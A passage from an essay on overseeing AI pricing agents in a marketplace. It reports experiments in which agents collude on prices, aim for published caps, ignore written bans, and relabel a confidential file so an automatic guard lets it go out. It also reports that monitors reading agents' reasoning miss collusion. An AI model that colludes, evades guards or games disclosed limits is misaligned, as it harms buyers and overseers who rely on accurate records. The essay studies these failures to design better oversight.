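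The program also used the same two measures to decide whom to fine, and its notices included the advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would improve its score whatever happened to prices. The advice might have had more effect than the fines, and testing this would require a fourth regime with the notices but no fines.

The program never tests how a firm would respond if its rival stopped cooperating, a test Tran and Yu ran on pricing agents. It can therefore also mistake a sensible division of labour for collusion. A fine would then push each firm to make more of the good that costs it $10 extra to produce.

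### When a written ban works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions "do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure". Their averages fit this, but the ban's effect varied by model. When Grok-4 Fast played a copy of itself, the ban lowered its average tier from 3.20 to 2.40, while the average for GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested GPT-5 Mini in a market where sellers set prices instead of quantities. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. When their prompts told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, which left them hardly any profit. Each version was run only five times, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

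In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling a smaller model, from DeepSeek, to avoid collusion raised its prices instead of lowering them. Two copies of the model initially charged an average of 1.67, above the competitive price of 1.47. They charged 1.90 and made less profit when told to avoid collusion. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel to the prompt raised the average to 2.07, above the monopoly price. The researchers think the extra text made the model worse at pricing, and found that similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4.

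Bans seem to work best when an agent can easily tell whether an action would break them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave agents a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. Using an outside specialist often brought a higher reward than using one inside the organisation, but agents needed permission to send the file outside. Agents who weren't told this rule broke it in 46 of 384 episodes. A brief version of the rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed version reduced it to zero. The detailed version said that summarising or relabelling a file doesn't remove the restriction.

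An agent knows whether it is sending a file to another organisation, but it may not know whether making more of its cheaper product counts as dividing a market, particularly when the same prompt tells it to maximise profit. This evidence suggests that "never place an order through an account you control" would work better in the laptop marketplace than "do not collude", though the operator would still have to test the rule on each model.

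### Fines, vetoes and a third seller

The marketplace could also change how profitable collusion is. Garra compared three ways to restrain two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers whose prompt emphasised profitability. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, they scored 0.57 without any intervention. A warning that a regulator was watching lowered this to 0.24.

In the second version, a regulator deducted damages from the sellers' profits. It added up how much each seller had overcharged, gave older overcharges less and less weight, and took a larger share the longer prices had been high. The sellers saw their reduced profits but not the formula. The index fell to 0.08.

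The damages could lower prices without making high prices less profitable than competing. By Garra's formula, two sellers that stayed at 1.73, the average price without intervention, would each keep about 26 a round after damages, compared with 22 if they competed. Perhaps the sellers took the deductions as a sign that high prices had stopped working.

The third version added a seller that chose its price at random, close to the old competitive price. The two AI sellers then charged less than the new competitive price, with an index of −0.37. Some of that fall came from ordinary competition with an extra seller, and each version had only seven runs. But the third seller didn't detect or punish anything, so a marketplace might lower prices a good deal just by stopping the five laptop sellers from keeping newcomers out.

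Fines can also be too small to lower prices much. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* used a language model as a "Warden" to fine sellers. The Warden's fines were usually a few percent of profit, and the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. The program in *Institutional AI* took at least 35% of a round's profit.

The same method can also affect models differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had an overseer record sellers' prices, ask for one revision, or veto them. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices high whatever the overseer did. A marketplace that tested only Claude might adopt vetoes for every seller.

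The agents' private notes suggest why. DeepSeek treated the overseer's cap as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it, and Claude described the cap as something it had discovered about the market.

### Publishing the limit

GPT-5.4 mini's response is a problem for any rule that includes a number. Abdullah X tested the effect of telling agents the number. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and each requested an amount. The system reduced any request above 30 to 30. One version of the test disclosed this limit to the agents, and another hid it.

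Among agents that needed fewer than 30 units, how many asked for exactly 30?

| What the agents were told to maximise | Cap hidden | Cap visible | Cap visible, with a request to ask only for what they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| The group's total payoff | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Most agents ignored the cap, but publishing it changed what some asked for, even though it didn't change what they could get. This happened more often with agents working for the group, so good intentions didn't prevent it. Adding one sentence removed the effect, at least in this simple one-round game.

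Suppose the laptop marketplace announces that it will investigate any seller that cancels more than 5% of its orders. A seller that normally cancels 2% now knows it can cancel another 3% to hide late deliveries. The rules in *Institutional AI* have a similar gap. A fined firm can qualify for relief once concentration is at or below 0.65, which lets one firm keep 77% of a good, compared with 64% under competition. Runs under enforced rules ended with an average concentration of about 0.63. This may be a coincidence, since the notices to firms didn't include the 0.65 threshold.

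If the marketplace hides its rules instead, it creates the same problem as the diamond club's by-law, which let the board punish almost anything. A seller that doesn't know a rule can't comply with it or show that the marketplace misapplied it. It seems better to publish what sellers may not do and the penalty, but keep secret which orders the marketplace will check. A rule like "No cancelling an order to avoid a late delivery" doesn't give sellers a number to aim for, and sellers that don't know which orders will be checked can't obey the rule only on those.

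### What the overseer needs to know

If the marketplace enforces the score, it can keep doing so whatever the sellers charge. The sellers couldn't threaten to end the score agreement when someone undercuts their price floor, and a cartel that depended on that threat would collapse. They also couldn't cut off an honest rival by accusing it of gaming the score, unless they persuaded the marketplace to cut it off.

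But the overseers in these experiments had information that real ones wouldn't have. Garra gave the regulator the exact competitive price, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what competing firms would make from known costs and demand. A marketplace that doesn't know the cost of replacement batteries has gone up by $40 might estimate the competitive price of a laptop at $360 and start fining sellers that charge $400.

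Reading the agents' reasoning wouldn't solve this. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared the reasons that pricing agents gave with what actually drove their prices. Of the models tested in groups of three, GPT-5 gave the most accurate reasons, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it price more or less competitively. The profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a second model that read the first model's reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32–34% throughout.

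Altering a model in this way could also be a remedy, since it brought prices to 1.49, almost the competitive level. But a marketplace usually can't access the internals of sellers' models. The same researchers would instead require agents to be certified before they may sell, by passing a test of how they price against varied rivals, and would cancel the certificate if the firm later changed the prompt.

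An overseer also has to keep sellers from editing the records it relies on. In Abdullah X's file experiment, one automatic guard checked the file's current label. Agents could relabel or reformat the file so that it looked safe to send, and they sent it in 22 of the 96 episodes that offered this opportunity. A guard that checked the original permission stopped every attempt. Similarly, if the laptop marketplace counts faulty returns by the reason the seller enters, a seller can change "faulty" to "customer changed their mind", so the marketplace should ask the buyer for the reason.

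The marketplace can also gain when buyers pay more. Suppose it takes a 10% commission. It earns $36,000 if it sells 1,000 laptops at $360, but $36,800 if a price floor of $400 reduces sales to 920. The marketplace has a good reason to keep the score honest, because buyers who stop trusting it may leave, but much less reason to look for a price floor. Someone else, such as a competition authority, should watch the prices.

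### What to leave to the sellers

None of these experiments compared an outside enforcer with sellers who enforce a rule themselves, so they can't show which protects buyers better. Sellers may notice a breach first, which is the argument for leaving some of the enforcement to them.

Suppose a seller places 20 fake orders a month, and the marketplace checks 1% of all orders at random. The chance that it checks at least one of the fakes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a month, so the seller can expect to go undetected for five or six months. A rival that watches the listings every day might notice 20 high ratings from new accounts within hours. If the rival reports them, the marketplace can check all of that seller's payments at once.

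Sellers may also recognise a new kind of gaming before the marketplace has a rule against it. The long-lasting groups Ostrom studied had a similar advantage, because their monitors often used the shared resource themselves or answered to those who did.

Sellers can abuse the power to report one another, though. The four that charge $400 could each send ten complaints a month about the one that charges $350. One of them could even buy high ratings for that rival to get it suspended. The marketplace should find out who paid for fake orders before it punishes the seller that received them. It should also ignore complaints about low prices and give less weight to complaints from sellers whose earlier ones turned out to be false.

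Sellers may instead report nothing. Many of the agents that Zarov and colleagues tested refused to sign a falsified safety report but didn't tell the regulator. The marketplace might have to reward accurate reports, as the European Commission did when it waived fines for Barclays and UBS because they had revealed cartels.

Sellers may sometimes need to act before the marketplace can. It could let them pause referrals to a suspected cheat for three days, after which referrals resume unless the marketplace has confirmed the breach. An honest seller would then lose at most three days of referrals to a false accusation. But if the others accused it again every fourth day, it would get almost no referrals, so the marketplace would also have to limit how often they can pause the same seller.
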